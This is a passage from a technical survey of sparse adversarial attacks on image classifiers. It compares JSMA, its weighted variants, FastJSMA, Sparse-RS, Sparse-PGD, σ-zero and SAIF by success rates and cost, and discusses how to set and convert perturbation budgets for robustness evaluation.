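Papernot's team tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. This version had a test accuracy of 99.41%. They took 30,000 MNIST images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong digits, making 270,000 attempts. The attack reached its target within the cap in 97.10% of them. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

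The attack had the most trouble producing 1s and 7s and the least producing 0s, 8s and 9s, which is plausible for a method that can only add white. When it started from a completely black image, the pixels it switched on formed a recognisable digit for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, so at least some of the features that JSMA selects are meaningful to people.

Fully white specks on a black background are easy to see, so the team tested whether people could still read the altered digits. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. Most of the altered images therefore met the definition of an adversarial example, but a few of those counted as successful attacks were probably misread by people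 too.

The 97% figure describes one network from 2015 and doesn't carry over even to a close copy. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) reran JSMA with the same cap on two of their own LeNet-5 networks, which had similar accuracy on clean data. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of attempts against the network with 98.94% test accuracy, measured on the first 1,000 test images. Against the other, which had 99.49% test accuracy, it succeeded in 87.3% of attempts on all the test images that the network classified correctly.

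### The cost of searching pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features:

| Image | Features | Pairs to score in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 11.3 billion |

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that Carlini and Wagner found JSMA too computationally demanding to run on models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Storing one 32-bit score for each pair of features in a single ImageNet image would take 45 gigabytes.

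Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack didn't have this difficulty, because it doesn't compare pairs. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them two at a time. Theirs starts by letting every pixel change, runs an attack that minimises the L2 length of the change, restores the pixels that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. JSMA counts each colour value as a separate feature, so changing all three colours of one pixel counts as 3. Carlini and Wagner count it as 1, except when they compare their attack with JSMA.

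Their attack finds smaller sets of features but is slow. Combey's team ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where it succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed 25 features on average. Producing nine adversarial examples from one image took about an hour and a half on a graphics processor. The team's variants of JSMA took 100 seconds for the same task. In a larger test, those variants changed 37 to 39 features on average.

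JSMA need not take much more computation when a model has more labels. The paper defines the saliency score using the whole Jacobian, but calculating it requires only a and b. b is the gradient of the sum of all the other raw scores, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Two backward passes, one for the target's raw score and one for this sum, therefore give the exact saliency score of every feature, however many labels the model has. The main remaining obstacle is handling pairs of features.

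### Dropping the fixed target

Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted JSMA lowers the true label's score instead of raising a target's, and stops as soon as the model outputs any other label. In every round, their maximal JSMA considers both raising and lowering features for each label, then makes the change with the highest saliency. It also records the direction in which it last moved each feature so that it doesn't undo its own changes.

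With probabilities and no cap, maximal JSMA fooled an ordinary MNIST network on every image, changing 14.9 features on average, and a CIFAR-10 network on 99.9% of images, changing 17.4. The extra freedom did not always reduce the number of features changed. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with T = 1, maximal JSMA changed 19.1 features on average, compared with 15.5 for the targeted attack that brightens pixels. One likely reason is that the targeted figure comes from the best of nine complete runs, one for each target, whereas maximal JSMA makes a single run and can change direction partway through.

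### Weighting labels by their probability

JSMA treats all the wrong labels alike, including those to which the model already gives almost no probability. Combey's team gives the example of an input for which the model's probabilities are 0.50 for label 1, 0.49 for label 2, 0.01 for label 3 and 0 for label 4. The attacker's target is label 2. Lowering the raw score of label 4 doesn't help the attacker, because its probability is already 0.

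Suppose that raising feature A changes the four raw scores at rates of +2, +1, 0 and −5, and raising feature B changes them at rates of −1, +1, 0 and 0. For A, a = 1 and b = −3, so JSMA gives it a score of 3. For B, a = 1 and b = −1, for a score of 1. JSMA chooses A. The effect on the target's probability follows from the formula

∂log F_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠t} F_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ,

where Z_k is the raw score of label k. For A this comes to 0.51 − 1 = −0.49, and for B to 0.51 + 0.5 = 1.01. Feature A, which JSMA prefers, makes the target less likely.

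Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) multiplies each wrong label's derivative by that label's probability before adding them up. For A, the sum becomes +1, which has the wrong sign, so its score is zero. B scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and is chosen. Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also multiplies a and b by 1 − xᵢ, the amount by which a feature can still increase, so that the attack doesn't use up its cap on pixels that are already nearly white.

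Combey's team compared the three attacks on the test images that their networks classified correctly, aiming each image at all nine wrong labels and allowing 56 rounds:

| Attack | Success on MNIST | Features changed | Success on CIFAR-10 | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| WJSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| TJSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

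The feature counts are averages over successful attempts only. They probably understate the improvement, because the weighted attacks also succeed on inputs where JSMA fails, which are presumably harder. The weights bring the ranking by raw scores closer to the ranking by the gradient of the target's log probability, which is the same as JSMA-F's. This may explain why Wiyatno and Xu found that JSMA-F needed fewer changes than JSMA-Z on networks whose gradients had not vanished.

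The same weighting improves attacks that have no fixed target. On 1,000 images of German traffic signs, maximal JSMA succeeded on 98.4%, changed 19.0 features on average and took 7,470 seconds. The weighted maximal version succeeded on 99.4%, with 15.5 features and 6,302 seconds. A non-targeted TJSMA that only raises features succeeded on 96.9%, with 15.9 features and 660 seconds. Compared with that attack, the weighted maximal version's search over every label and both directions raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points but took nearly ten times as long.

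### FastJSMA

Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, a paper at the 2025 computer-vision conference ICCV, dispense with both the Jacobian and the pairs. Their attack is non-targeted and needs two gradients for each attempt. Both come from a loss that compares the model's outputs with an artificial label:

- For the suppression gradient, g⁻, the artificial label equals the model's own output, except that the entry for the current label is 1 lower.
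- For the excitation gradient, g⁺, the entry for the current label is 1 lower and every other entry is 1 higher.

FastJSMA divides each gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies g⁻ by the number of labels N, and adds the two. It then changes the features with the largest totals, ignoring any below a threshold.

The attack also tries out likely wrong labels. It takes about √N labels that the model ranks highest after the current one, where N is the total number of labels. For each of them in turn, it adds √N to that label's entry in the artificial label for g⁻. It stops at the first attempt that fools the model. If none does, it makes a last attempt without favouring any label. The rule gives 10 candidates for CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, and 32 for ImageNet, which has 1,000. It would give about 3 for CIFAR-10, but Gao's team used 10, which is enough to cover all nine wrong labels.

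They tested the attacks on ResNet-18 networks, with a limit of 8 changed pixels for CIFAR images and 196 for ImageNet images. The paper puts both limits at about 0.78% of the pixels, which is right for CIFAR, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is only 0.39%. The JSMA in this comparison is the non-targeted version, and times are averages per image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Time | CIFAR-100 success | Time | ImageNet success | Time |
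|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.6% | 3 µs | 15.3% | 3 µs | 3.0% | 8 µs |
| JSMA | 43.8% | 11,769 µs | 43.9% | 61,166 µs | out of memory | – |
| WJSMA | 51.6% | 8,641 µs | 49.8% | 51,065 µs | out of memory | – |
| FastJSMA | 44.0% | 339 µs | 45.3% | 751 µs | 54.9% | 7,908 µs |

FastJSMA took 2.9% of JSMA's time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, with about the same success rate. The success rates are far below those in earlier papers, mainly because 8 pixels is a tight limit. With a limit of 50 pixels, FastJSMA succeeded on 69.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. WJSMA was the most successful attack, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100, but it took 25 and 68 times as long as FastJSMA.

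Gao's team calls FastJSMA an approximation of JSMA in some places and "mathematically equivalent" to it in others. The two are not equivalent in general, because JSMA multiplies a feature's two effects and FastJSMA adds them. Suppose that g⁻ and g⁺, after scaling, measured exactly how much a feature lowers the current label and how much it raises the others. With N = 10, FastJSMA gives a feature with effects of 3 and 0.1 a score of 10 × 3 + 0.1 = 30.1, and a feature with effects of 1.5 and 1.5 a score of 16.5. Multiplying gives 0.3 and 2.25, which reverses the order. FastJSMA also gives a score of 39 to a feature with effects of 4 and −1, which JSMA rejects because it lowers the other labels too. The two rankings agree when the outputs are probabilities, since both effects of a feature are then the same size, but then the gradient of a single probability would be enough to rank the features.

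The experiments also suggest that FastJSMA is not equivalent to JSMA. Equivalent attacks would produce the same perturbations, but on CIFAR-100 the average L2 length was 1.75 for FastJSMA's perturbations and 1.55 for JSMA's. On CIFAR-10, FastJSMA with a single candidate label succeeded on 35.2% of images, compared with 43.8% for JSMA, and it matched JSMA only when it could try up to ten labels. Using g⁻ alone gave a success rate of 35.8% and g⁺ alone 30.7%, so combining them does help.

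Part of the gain in speed probably comes from computing the saliency map less often. JSMA recomputes it after every pair, or four times for 8 pixels. FastJSMA's running time stayed between 318 and 411 µs as the limit rose from 2 pixels to 50. That would be hard to achieve with a new gradient for every pixel, although the paper describes the attack as changing one pixel per iteration. The exact saliency score doesn't need all N rows of the Jacobian, because two backward passes are enough to compute a and b exactly. An attack that did this and then scored single features instead of pairs would also fit in memory on ImageNet. Comparing FastJSMA with that attack would show how much accuracy FastJSMA loses by approximating, and how much of its speed comes from not scoring pairs.

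## When the features with the largest gradients are the wrong ones to perturb

An attacker who can change k features wants the set that raises the loss most when changed together. The gradient only measures how fast the loss rises with each feature separately, starting from the current input. For a linear model whose features can all change by the same amount, the k features with the largest gradients are the best set. In other cases they can be a poor choice, for at least three reasons.

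### Three ways a ranking goes wrong

Some features can barely change because they are already near the limit of their range. Suppose pixel values can't exceed 1, and one pixel has a gradient of 2 and a value of 0.98, so it can rise by only 0.02. Another has a gradient of 0.5 and a value of 0.2, so it can rise by 0.8. Raising the brighter pixel to its limit adds 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 to the loss, while raising the darker one adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Choosing the pixel with the larger gradient therefore gives a tenth of the gain. Multiplying each gradient by how far the feature can move in that gradient's direction fixes this, and Taylor JSMA does much the same.

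The gradient can also miss features that raise the loss only when they change together. Suppose the loss is x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, and all three features start at 0 and can rise to 1. The gradient is (0, 0, 0.1), because raising either x₁ or x₂ alone does nothing while the other is 0. An attacker who follows the gradient raises x₃ to 1, which increases the loss by 0.1. Raising both x₁ and x₂ to 1 would increase it by 1, ten times as much. Recomputing the gradient after changing x₃ doesn't help, because the derivatives for x₁ and x₂ are still zero. Scoring pairs of features, as JSMA does, doesn't help either, because JSMA only adds up their separate derivatives. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 does help, because x₁ and x₂ then each have a derivative of 0.5, five times that of x₃.

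The third problem is saturation, where the model's response is flat at the current input but steep further on. For example, if the loss is max(0, x₁ − 0.3) + 0.1x₂ and both features are 0, the gradient is (0, 0.1). Raising x₁ to 1 would increase the loss by 0.7, even though its gradient is zero, while raising x₂ to 1 would increase it by only 0.1. Many networks contain units like the first term, which output zero until their input passes a threshold.

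When the final output saturates, the whole gradient shrinks, and once its entries round to zero, it can no longer rank the features. Defensive distillation, described in the previous section, unintentionally benefits from this effect. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute raw scores of an ordinary MNIST network summed to 5.8 on average, compared with 482 for one distilled at temperature 100. Distillation at that temperature had cut the success rate of JSMA to 0.45%.

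Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by 100 before converting them to probabilities, and scored pixels by the derivatives of those probabilities. They also replaced JSMA's product of two effects with a difference, which for probabilities still ranks pixels by the gradient of the target's probability. Using this ranking, recomputed during the attack, they made the distilled network give the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of attempts, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack on the ordinary network succeeded in 86% of attempts, with 45 pixels, so the distilled network was no harder to fool.

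### Why there is no general repair

Interactions between features are harder to deal with, because the effect of changing one feature depends on which others change. An attacker can choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image in about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways. Finding the smallest set of changes that fools a model is NP-hard (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024, *σ-zero*), so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

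Projected gradient descent (PGD) works poorly under an L0 budget, which limits how many features can change. Under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, any weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, but this isn't always true under L0. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one feature, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), changes two. PGD₀, Croce and Hein's version of PGD for L0, takes a gradient step, keeps the k largest changes and resets the rest to zero. A new feature is kept only if a single step changes it enough to displace one of the current k. According to *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), this makes the attack very likely to get stuck in a local maximum.

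### Random search over pixels and colours

One way around the problem is to ignore the gradient. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, needs only the model's scores. It starts with k random pixels and gives each an extreme colour, with every colour value at either 0 or 1. It then repeats three steps:

1. Restore some of the changed pixels and pick the same number of new ones at random.
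2. Give the new pixels random extreme colours.
3. Keep the new version if it reduces the true label's lead over the best wrong label, and otherwise go back.

The search swaps fewer pixels per round over time, so it starts with broad changes and ends with small refinements. Each trial measures the actual effect of a large change, so the search doesn't favor pixels that have no room to change, and flat gradients don't mislead it. When a round swaps several pixels, it also tests their combined effect.

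Croce and colleagues compared Sparse-RS with gradient attacks on two ordinarily trained ImageNet models, letting each attack change up to 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels. JSMA-CE, their adaptation of JSMA, ranks pixels by the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. They also ran versions of the gradient attacks that estimate the gradient from the model's scores. Attacks without access to gradients could query the model up to 10,000 times per image. The table gives the error rate on 500 images, including those the model got wrong without any attack.

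| Attack | Gradient | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE | exact | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA-CE | estimated | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD₀ | exact | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD₀ | estimated | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Sparse-RS | none | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Random search produced more than twice the error rate that the gradient ranking did. An attack that ranked the pixels only once would probably do no better than JSMA-CE, which works in repeated rounds. JSMA-CE also did worse with the exact gradient than with an estimate, possibly because errors in the estimate kept it from choosing pixels that only looked promising. PGD₀, which can drop pixels it chose earlier, made much better use of the exact gradient.

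Sparse-RS changed 150 pixels, about 0.3% of each image, and fooled VGG-16 on every image that the model had classified correctly. It needed a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. Ordinary models, which are an easier test than models trained to resist attacks, evidently have so many vulnerable sets of pixels that an almost random search can find one.

### Separate records of where and how much

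Sparse-PGD uses gradients again, but splits the perturbation into magnitudes, p, and a mask, m. The magnitudes hold a proposed change for every colour value in the image, including those the attack isn't currently changing. The mask has one entry per pixel, which is 1 for at most k pixels and 0 for the rest. The perturbation is the entry-by-entry product δ = p × m.

Zhong and Liu update the magnitudes with the sign steps of L∞ PGD, limited only by the valid range. The mask can't be updated in small steps because its entries can only be 0 or 1. Instead, the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.

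The gradient for a pixel's score contains the product of the loss gradient and the proposed change. This product estimates how much the loss would increase if the attack made that change, so it accounts for how far the pixel can move. In the earlier example, once both changes have reached their limits, the product is 0.04 for the bright pixel and 0.4 for the dark one, so the dark pixel's score gets the larger update.

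The attack starts from random magnitudes and a random mask, which helps it find features that interact. If it has switched on x₁ in the example x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, with a change of 0.5, the derivative for x₂ is 0.5 instead of 0, so the score for x₂ can rise. If the mask stays the same for three rounds and the model's prediction is still correct, the attack draws new random scores.

The magnitudes can be updated with either of two gradients. When a pixel is switched off, changing its proposed magnitude does not alter the image, so the true gradient for that magnitude is zero. The projected gradient keeps these zeros and refines only the pixels in the current mask. The unprojected gradient updates the proposals for all pixels, so a pixel already has a useful change prepared if the attack switches it on later. Zhong and Liu weight the unprojected gradient by each pixel's score, mapped to the range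 from 0 to 1, but this does not affect the step because the weights are positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign. The projected version is better at improving a promising set of pixels and the unprojected version at exploring other sets, and Zhong and Liu run both when they test a model.

They also added the parts of the attack one at a time, against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1 attacks. With 20 changed pixels, PGD₀ without restarts left the model with 49.4% accuracy. Splitting the perturbation into magnitudes and a mask made the attack weaker, at 58.0%. Adding continuous scores for the mask lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and random redrawing lowered it to 18.1%. The attack therefore benefits from changing which pixels it perturbs gradually, and from abandoning a selection that stalls.

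### A smooth count of changed features

Instead of fixing k, σ-zero looks for the smallest set of changes that fools the model. The L0 count gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all and is flat everywhere else. Cinà and colleagues replace it with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),  with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The slope at 0.01 is about a thousand times the slope at 0.5, so minimizing the count pushes small changes back towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

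The attack minimises this count, divided by the number of features, plus a loss based on the true label's lead over the best wrong label. Once the model is wrong, that loss has no gradient, and only the count still drives the attack. If the shrinking perturbation lets the model recover, the loss comes back into play. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
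2. Take a step down the gradient and clip the result to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
4. Raise τ if the model is wrong and lower it if the model is right.

The threshold τ starts at 0.3 and the step size starts at 1. The step size and the adjustments to τ both shrink as the attack runs. The attack returns the adversarial example with the fewest changes among those it found.

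Clipping before applying the threshold keeps σ-zero from selecting pixels that have too little room to change. A pixel at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the attack discards the change. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry keeps the steps from becoming too small when the gradient is small everywhere. σ-zero would still fail on the interaction example, because it starts at the unmodified input, where the derivatives for x₁ and x₂ are exactly zero, but real images seldom sit at such a point.

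Without the threshold, the smooth count does little to limit how many values the attack changes. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, an attack using only the smooth count and the rescaled gradient changed a median of 3,070 of the 3,072 colour values, most of them presumably by tiny amounts. Adding a fixed threshold reduced the median to 32. An adaptive threshold left the median at 32 and raised the success rate within 50 changes slightly, from 71.7% to 73.0%. Adaptation helped more when the attack did not rescale the gradient, reducing the median from 505 to 65.

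Liu, Li and Chen (2024), in *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization*, use almost the same smooth count to attack time-series classifiers. They don't use a threshold to set small changes to zero, so they measure sparsity by counting changes smaller than one millionth. Even so, their perturbations were occasionally slightly less sparse than those from an L1 penalty.

### Limiting the number and the size of changes together

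A few pixels in extreme colours can be easy to see, so SAIF (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) limits the size of each change as well as the number of changes. It separates the mask from the magnitudes, an idea that Sparse-PGD borrowed. It updates both with the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the best mask and magnitudes for a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards them. Every step stays within the constraints, so the attack needs no projection. However, the constraint on the mask only limits the sum of its entries, so a mixture of several masks with k nonzero entries each can have more than k nonzero entries.

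Imtiaz and colleagues ran SAIF for up to 100 iterations against Inception-v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They report that with 100 colour values changed and no extra limit on the size of each change, SAIF succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 35.3% for GreedyFool, another sparse attack, and 5.7% for a version of PGD₀. When each colour value could change by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, SAIF succeeded on 89.0% of images with 1,000 changes, compared with 40.5% for GreedyFool. SAIF took 15 seconds per image, about ten times as long as the version of PGD₀.

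### How the attacks compare

Zhong and Liu tested these attacks on ResNet-18 variants trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack could change up to 20 pixels per image. Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS ran for up to 10,000 iterations. PGD₀ and SAIF ran for 300 iterations without a target and another 300 for each of the nine wrong labels, and PGD₀ also had five restarts. The table shows the models' accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

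| Model's training | No attack | SAIF | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 84.6% | 42.7% | 21.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| Against L2 attacks | 89.8% | 48.0% | 17.2% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Against L1 attacks | 80.7% | 55.6% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
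| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% |

All of the attacks succeed against the ordinary model, so the results on it hardly distinguish them. On the models trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, SAIF does far worse than PGD₀, whereas Imtiaz and colleagues found the reverse. The two papers tested different models, and Zhong and Liu gave PGD₀ many more attempts than its default settings do. A new attack's lead over an older one can depend heavily on how carefully the researchers ran the older one.

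Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with the same attacks except SAIF. They gave each gradient attack up to 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS up to 2,000, because Sparse-RS needs no backward passes. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it met the limit k, as the other attacks do. Their k counts colour values, so the 20 pixels in the table above would be up to 60 changes here. Higher figures now mean a stronger attack, and images the model already got wrong count as successes.

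| Model | k | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 50 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 50 | 36.2% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, another model trained against L1 attacks | 50 | 45.0% | 63.0% | 75.9% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 100 | – | 89.3% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
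| ImageNet, transformer trained against L∞ attacks | 100 | – | 45.9% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 78.8% |

σ-zero usually came first, with its largest leads on ImageNet. The paper says that it lost in only one of 18 configurations, to Sparse-PGD. That is slightly too generous, because its results also put Sparse-RS ahead on one MNIST network with 24 changes, by 98.9% to 98.1%. The weaker showing of Sparse-RS on ImageNet partly reflects its limit of 2,000 queries, a fifth of what Croce and colleagues had allowed. Random search improves slowly as images get larger, and its success rate drops sharply when it has only a hundred or so iterations.

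When Cinà's team kept running σ-zero to find the smallest perturbation, it fooled the ordinary ResNet-18 by changing a median of 5 of the 150,528 colour values, taking 1.2 seconds per image. The closest competing attack, which started from an image the model already misclassified and worked back towards the original, needed 7 changes and 232 seconds.

### What the search costs

Ranking the features once takes one forward and one backward pass. With the early stop at 100 changes, σ-zero averaged 190 passes per image on the ordinary ResNet-18, roughly 100 times as many as a single ranking, and took 0.06 seconds on a fast graphics processor. On the transformer, it averaged 490 passes, roughly 250 times as many, and took 0.70 seconds. Sparse-RS used 390 forward passes and took 0.32 seconds on the ResNet-18, and used 1,170 and took 1.12 seconds on the transformer.

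Models that resist the attacks take longer to test, because most runs continue to the limit. Zhong and Liu timed the attacks on 1,000 images against a CIFAR-10 model they had trained on sparse perturbations. The two versions of Sparse-PGD took 42 and 45 minutes, Sparse-RS took 59 minutes, SAIF took about 2 hours, and PGD₀ took 12.5 hours.

The extra computation does not help if the gradients are misleading. In Zhong and Liu's comparison, the model trained on Sparse-PGD's own perturbations kept at least 75% accuracy under every gradient attack but only 36.2% under random search. More than half of its apparent robustness was due to gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Zhong and Liu therefore combine Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search attack, in a test suite called Sparse-AutoAttack, and count an image as robust only if the model classifies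 it correctly under both attacks.

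## Setting the perturbation budget

"ε = 0.1" can mean several things for an attack on a CIFAR-10 model. Under L∞, it lets each colour value change by a tenth of its range if values run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 255, a change of 0.1 disappears when the image is saved in whole numbers. Under L2, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. For others to repeat a result, a researcher has to report the norm, the limit (ε, k or both), the units of the features and their valid range. Readers also need the reason for the limit, because it determines how much a failure within the limit matters.

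A budget set as a count, k, must also specify a unit. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count pixels, while Cinà and colleagues count colour values.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the budget as part of a threat model, which sets out the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a defence should withstand. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack meant to refute the claim must also stay within the threat model. If a developer claims robustness to changes with an L2 size of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L∞ size below 0.1 does not by itself refute the claim, because its L2 size on a CIFAR-10 image could be as large as 5.5.

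### Size and effort are separate limits

The budget fixes which perturbed inputs the attacker may use. The attacker's effort, measured in steps, restarts or queries, determines how thoroughly the attack searches them. *SWAP* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an attack on time-series classifiers, caps the change to each reading at 0.1 and runs 1,000 iterations. Raising the cap would add new inputs to search, which running more iterations would not.

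Searching longer at a fixed ε lowers the measured robust accuracy towards its true value. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count each forward or backward pass as one query. With an L2 limit of 3.0, one ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 16.8% after 4,000 queries per image, 15.7% after 8,000 and 15.5% after 12,000. The small last drop suggests that more queries would reveal few further adversarial examples with this search. A larger ε could lower the accuracy further even if the search were perfect. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting accuracy against budget on one curve and against iterations or queries on another.

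Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, use an iterative version of FGSM in which ε sets the size of each step but the total change has no limit. After 40 steps of 0.03, a reading can have moved by 1.2, so running the attack for longer also gives it a larger budget.

### Grounds for choosing a limit

The budget ε must be small enough to justify the usual assumption that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. With colour values between 0 and 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model can do better under attack than always predicting the most common label. The data may require a smaller ε. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them is d/2 from both, so no model can be robust on both pictures at ε = d/2.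 *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) argues more generally that researchers should consider the data set's characteristics when choosing ε.

A perturbation can leave the correct label unchanged and still be obvious, like white specks on a handwritten digit. If an attack has to get past a person or an automated detector, the limit on its perturbations must be tighter, and it may have to depend on where the changes fall. If nobody inspects the inputs, the changes don't need to be hidden.

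An engineer who worries more about faults than attackers can base the perturbation limit on the sensor's margin of error. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C, an L∞ limit of 0.5 °C covers every set of readings it could have returned for the same temperatures. An attack searches those readings for failures that random tests would miss. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how often noise would cause it.

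The choice of norm also matters. If 100 readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, the combined error typically has an L2 length of about 10s. But an L2 limit of 10s would also let an attacker change a single reading by 10s, which ordinary noise would almost never do.

The attacker's physical or technical limits may matter more than the size of the perturbation. Malware has to keep working after its author edits it, but Carlini and colleagues note that the edits needn't be small. If each feature is 0 or 1, recording only whether a program contains a certain function, an L∞ limit below 1 permits no change, so the natural limit is on the number of features changed. For images, Croce and Hein compare changing a limited number of pixels to broken pixels in a camera, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen.

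Researchers also choose a limit because others have used it, which makes their results comparable. This is the main reason they use 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017, and Scionis and colleagues list it among the current reference budgets, though they call testing at a single ε arbitrary. People can generally still recognise the images at 8/255, so it meets the requirement that the correct label stay the same, but 6/255 or 10/255 would meet it equally well. It is harder to argue that nobody would notice the change, since 8/255 is about 4.5 times the change made to the panda photograph. There is also no basis for choosing 8 specifically in camera noise or in any known attacker's abilities.

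### Converting between norms and scales

A perturbation that changes all n features by the full L∞ limit ε has an L2 norm of ε√n and an L1 norm of εn. For the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, which is about three and a half times the common L2 limit of 0.5.

However, the L2 limit lets an attacker change one colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit of 8/255. Neither budget contains the other, so robustness under one doesn't guarantee robustness under the other. The table applies the same conversion to the reference budgets that Scionis and colleagues give, assuming 224 × 224 colour images for ImageNet.

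| Data set | L∞ limit | Largest L2 length it allows | Usual L2 limit | Largest L1 size it allows | Usual L1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 96.4 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 2,361 | 40 |

A model's accuracy under attack depends heavily on which norm the tester uses to limit the perturbation, so calling a model "robust" means very little without naming the norm. One CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks kept 66.7% accuracy under the L∞ limit and 62.7% under the L2 limit, but only 7.8% under the L1 limit. A model trained against L2 attacks kept 44.0%, 77.1% and 43.6% under the same three limits.

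Rounding also limits how widely an attacker can spread an L1 budget. A budget of 40 spread evenly over an ImageNet image would change each colour value by about 0.07/255, which is too small for an 8-bit file to record. If the perturbation has to survive being saved, each change must be at least 1/255, so the attacker can change at most 40 × 255 = 10,200 of the 150,528 values.

Many models take inputs standardised by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between two versions of an image, but the division rescales that difference, so the budget must be rescaled too. A limit of 8/255 becomes 0.0314 / 0.247 = 0.127 for a channel with a standard deviation of 0.247, and 0.120 for a channel with a standard deviation of 0.262, so each channel needs its own ε.

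A tester who forgets the conversion and applies 8/255 to the standardised values allows a real change of only 0.0314 × 0.247 = 0.0077, or about 2/255. The attack then has about a quarter of its intended budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. Standardisation also changes the valid range. If the channel's average is 0.491, the range from 0 to 1 becomes −1.99 to 2.06, and clipping standardised values to 0 and 1 would badly distort the image. The safest solution is to make standardisation the first step of the model, so that the attacker works with the original colour values. A count k needs no conversion, because rescaling a feature does not affect whether it has changed.

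### Limiting the count and the size together

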